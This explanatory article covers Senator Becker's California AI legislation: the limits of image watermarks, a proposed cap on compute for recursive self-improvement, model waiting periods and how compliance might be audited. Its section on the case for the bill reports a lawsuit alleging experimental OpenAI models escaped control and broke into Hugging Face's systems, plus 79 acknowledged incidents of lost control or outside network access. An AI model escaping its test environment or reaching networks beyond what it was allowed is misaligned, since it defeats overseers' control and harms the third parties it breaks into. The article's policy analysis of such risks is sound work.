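ForensicVB's example shows why nobody should trust a caption, but it is a weak argument for repealing this rule, because an offender can type "AI-generated" onto a picture with any photo editor. Honest users, meanwhile, have lost a guaranteed option.

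Becker's own objection is stronger, but it also applies to hidden marks once platforms start displaying what they find. These notices will be harder to fake than captions, but someone who scrolls past ten pictures in 2027 and sees an AI notice on two of them may well assume that the other eight are real.

An invented example shows how large that mistake could be. Suppose 1,000 images are circulating and 300 are AI-made. Complying companies' systems made 180 of those 300 (60 percent), and the marks survive on 80 percent of the 180. Then 144 images have a readable mark and 856 don't. Of those 856, 156 (18 percent) are AI-made.

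A viewer should put the chance that a given image is AI-made at 30 percent before looking for a mark, and at 18 percent after finding none. The missing mark is some evidence that the picture is real, but far from proof.

Changing the invented figures shows what would help.

| Scenario | Images with no mark | AI-made images among them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 856 | 156 (18%) |
| Every mark survives | 820 | 120 (15%) |
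| Complying companies make 90% of the AI images | 784 | 84 (11%) |
| Starting figures, but half the real photos carry a camera mark | 506 | 156 (31%) |

With these numbers, wider compliance would help more than perfect watermarks, because 120 of the 156 missed images were never marked. If people put false AI marks on seven of the 700 real photographs, about 5 percent of the images marked as AI would be real.

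The averages also overstate how well the system detects deceptive images, because most people who make AI pictures aren't trying to fool anyone. People who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks. If ten of the 300 AI images were serious forgeries and all ten came from such generators, checking for marks would catch none of them.

The last row of the table concerns cameras. Legislative staff argued in 2025 that marking real photographs would be easier than marking fakes, because relatively few companies make cameras and phones. A camera mark would be good evidence that a photograph is real. But as more real photographs are marked, AI-made images make up a larger share of the unmarked ones. In the example, that share rises to 31 percent, slightly above where the viewer started, and someone who took a real photograph on an old phone would be less likely to be believed.

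## What else has Becker proposed on AI?

On December 7, 2026, Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill to limit how much computing power the leading AI companies can use to have AI systems build better AI systems. Unlike the AI Transparency Act, it would restrict how companies build AI. It also differs from Becker's earlier technology bills, which mostly dealt with personal information.

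### Data brokers, brain signals and schools

Becker's Delete Act (SB 362), which Newsom signed in October 2023, covers data brokers, which buy and sell information about people who have never dealt with them. Before the act, anyone who wanted brokers to delete their data had to contact hundreds of companies one at a time. The law required the state's privacy agency to build a website that sends a single deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start acting on those requests in August 2026.

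Two more of his bills became law in 2024. SB 1223 added "neural data" to the sensitive information that state privacy law protects. The term covers readings of brain or nerve activity, such as those from a headband that tracks concentration, but not guesses about someone's mental state based on other data. SB 1288 set up a working group to write guidance on AI in public schools.

Becker's SB 468, which stalled in the Senate in 2025, would have required businesses that use AI to help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, to run a security program for the personal information in those systems. Becker also joined Senator Steve Padilla, the lead author, on SB 243, the 2025 law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

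### What the new bill would do

In recursive self-improvement, a company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. The next model does those jobs better, so the one after it arrives sooner. The worry is that people will have less time to test each model and understand less about how it was made.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. (In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside backer who often helps draft a bill.) Both groups also sponsored SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's 2025 law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state.

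Becker's office posted a video announcing the bill, dated December 4, but he couldn't have formally introduced the bill before the new legislative session opened on December 7. The bill's name has also caused some confusion. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Frontier AI Safety Act".

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the fullest early description of the proposal. The first measure it describes is a monthly public report in which each company would state how much computing power went to safety work on its most advanced models and how much went to making them more capable. Computing power is scarce and expensive, so the split is better evidence of a company's priorities than its press releases are. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing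 power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It broke up the team less than a year later, and outsiders had to rely on anonymous accounts in the press to learn how much the team had received.

Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the cost was still being worked out. If the company chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient.

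### How the cap might work

The third part caps the share of computing power that can go to recursive self-improvement. Focal News gives no figure for the cap, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of computing power a month. It uses 550 to answer customers, 250 for research and training that its staff direct, 150 for research that its AI systems carry out to improve the next model, and 50 for safety. Under a 10 percent cap, the lab would have to cut the AI-run research from 150 units to 100. If the cap were instead 10 percent of the 450 units not used for customers, the limit would be 45, and the lab would have to cut that research by 70 percent.

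The choice of base also affects which companies do well. If serving customers counts toward the total, a company with a popular chatbot gets a bigger allowance than a rival that only does research.

A percentage cap also rises as the company grows. If this lab doubled its computing power to 2,000 units, it could use 200 for self-improvement, more than it used before the cap. Better software has a similar effect, because a lab that learns to do the same research with half the computing power can do twice as much under the same limit. A fixed percentage would therefore slow the leading labs less than it seems to, unless the state kept lowering it.

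Another question is what counts as self-improvement. When an engineer asks an AI model to write the code for a training run, writing the code takes very little computing power and the run takes an enormous amount. If only the writing counts, this kind of work will never bring a lab near the cap. If the run also counts because an AI wrote its code, nearly all training at a modern lab might count. A workable law needs a definition somewhere between these two, and it will probably be the most contested one in the bill.

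### The waiting period and the quarterly review

A company would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Under a hypothetical 60-day wait, a lab that finished a model on March 1 couldn't use it to train others until April 30, though it could keep using its older models. If the lab needed each generation to build the next, and normally took four months per generation, the wait would cut its output from three generations a year to two.

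This part of the bill addresses a gap, because a rule that applies when a company releases a model to the public doesn't cover a model the company uses only internally, where it could speed up research the most. SB 53 requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't make them wait. Read narrowly, Becker's rule could oddly allow a company to sell a new model to the public but bar its own researchers from using it to train anything.

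The California Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. The office mostly coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods, but SB 53 also made it the place where AI developers report safety problems. Deciding whether a cap should be 10 percent or 8 takes much more expertise than receiving reports, so the office would need to compete with AI labs for staff. Companies may dislike the quarterly schedule, since the limits could change twice during a six-month training run.

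*California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026) describes the office's powers differently. In its account, the office could step in only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit research on the most advanced models, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, and require companies to devote a set percentage of their computing power to reducing risks.

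A standing cap would bind companies from the day it took effect, while a conditional one might never bind them if the office couldn't, or didn't want to, establish that things were moving too fast. The report also says lawmakers would make the findings that trigger the cap, which would be unusual because agencies normally make them. Only the bill's text can show which version is right.

### The five fastest labs

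Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he didn't name them. "Fastest" could refer to test scores, computing power or the rate of improvement, and each could produce a different list. If it means the rate of improvement, a lab that obeyed the cap might slow down enough to drop off the list, and the cap would no longer apply to it. The sixth-fastest lab would have no cap and could catch up.

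The narrow scope does have an advantage. Five large companies are far easier to check than the many small developers that SB 1000 covers.

### The case for it

"We need to make sure humans control AI and not AI controlling humans," Becker said at the Capitol, according to Focal News. He also told reporters that AI must be safe and "interpretable", according to KFI AM 640, meaning that people should be able to work out why a system does what it does. None of the reported provisions directly requires interpretability, although labs that had to publish their safety spending might spend more on it. Becker's announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, gives the aim as ensuring that safety "keeps pace with innovation".

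Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the safety research firm Guidelight AI Standards, argued that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks on government.

In November, Bonta's office sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing of new models over the summer. Bonta said that experimental models had escaped the company's control and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and others. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks.

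These incidents are good evidence that a leading lab can lose control of its own models during testing, but weaker evidence for a cap on self-improvement. A lab that used 5 percent of its computing power for AI-run research could still leave a test environment unsecured. The waiting period would help more than the cap if the lab used it to secure the new model before giving it real work.

### Objections, and what the companies have said

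Focal News notes that Anthropic is among the companies that have warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to people losing control of AI. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. This is quite different from endorsing Becker's bill, because a court would act against a particular program after hearing evidence about it, while a cap would apply to all five companies whether or not anyone had shown that their work was dangerous.

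The companies could fairly object that monthly public reports would show rivals, including foreign ones, where each lab was putting its resources. They could also object that the cap might restrict work its supporters want. Using AI systems to find and fix flaws in a lab's next model, for example, is both safety research and AI improving AI. An exemption for safety research would solve this problem, but every lab would then want to call its research safety research.

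### Can a state measure this?

Measuring total computing use is the easy part, because companies know how many chips they have, and the software that assigns work to them normally records who ran each job and for how long. An evaluator with access to these records could compare them with electricity use to look for chips the company had left out.

The purpose of a job is much harder to establish. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and the records for the job look the same whichever label the company gives it. An evaluator could pick jobs at random, read the code and question the researchers. This would catch a company that lied outright, but not one that resolved every doubtful case in its own favor.

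The hypothetical lab could get under the 10 percent cap by relabeling 50 of the 150 units as safety research, without changing any of its work. This would also double its published safety spending, from 50 to 100. The bill's success would depend heavily on definitions strict enough to prevent this and on evaluators who could see inside the labs.

### Should California wait for Congress?

Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass such a law, and that California had a particular responsibility to lead because the industry is based there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state. Bonta has argued for years that states should be free to act. In November 2025, he joined a group of 36 attorneys general in opposing a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta,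 Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In a separate letter to Congress about the bill, he wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

When Becker proposed SB 942 in 2024, trade associations asked California to wait for federal standards. That argument is stronger this time. A company can mark the pictures it makes for Californians without changing much else, but it can't run its research at one speed for California and another for everyone else. In practice, a state cap would apply nationwide, even though most Americans can't vote for the people who set it.

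Becker's cap might also face a legal challenge. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even when farmers raise them in other states. A court could see the cap differently, because the pork law concerned a product sold in California, while the cap would govern research that may take place in a Texas data center and may never lead to a product. If the cap applied only to computing inside California, companies could move the work out of state.

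The argument for acting now is that Congress may take years to pass a law, and AI self-improvement may arrive sooner. A state law would also produce monthly data on how the labs use their computing power, which Congress currently lacks. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, contends that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. For that reason, the reports might be worth having even without a cap, and they would be easier to defend in court than a cap.

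### The moratorium is someone else's bill

Other California legislation proposed the same day would temporarily halt self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines this moratorium with human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Focal News attributes the package to Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, along with a companion bill on continuous oversight by outside evaluators. In the invented lab, McNerney's pause would cut self-improvement work from 150 units to zero, while a 10 percent cap under Becker's bill would leave 100. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls Becker's approach "speed limits."

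The Assure Act, also in the news on December 7, is a separate proposal. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that it would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more of them.

Legislators had promised something like this at an Assembly hearing on SB 53 in October, where they questioned company executives about cases in which AI agents had escaped control. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said a comprehensive package of bills would follow as soon as the new session began.

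California normally requires 30 days to pass before a committee can hear a new bill, so Becker's can't advance until January. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, leaves office that month. If the bill passes, his successor will decide whether to sign it.

### Did Becker's concerns change?

Becker's public statements suggest that his concerns about AI changed fairly recently. In 2024, he talked mostly about deceptive content. His bills from 2023 to 2025 added privacy, and SB 243 added the safety of children who talk to chatbots. In August 2026, he still described the danger as people using AI to deceive other people, but by December he was talking about AI controlling humans.

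Becker may well have held both concerns for years, but a senator promoting a bill about labels on pictures has little reason to bring up runaway AI. The summer's incidents at OpenAI, and Bonta's lawsuit over them, would also have made loss of control much easier to raise in Sacramento than it was in 2024.

His preferred remedy has changed less. The new bill, like the AI Transparency Act, starts by requiring companies to disclose information only they have and having someone else check it. The cap and the waiting period are the main departure, because they would restrict what companies may do.
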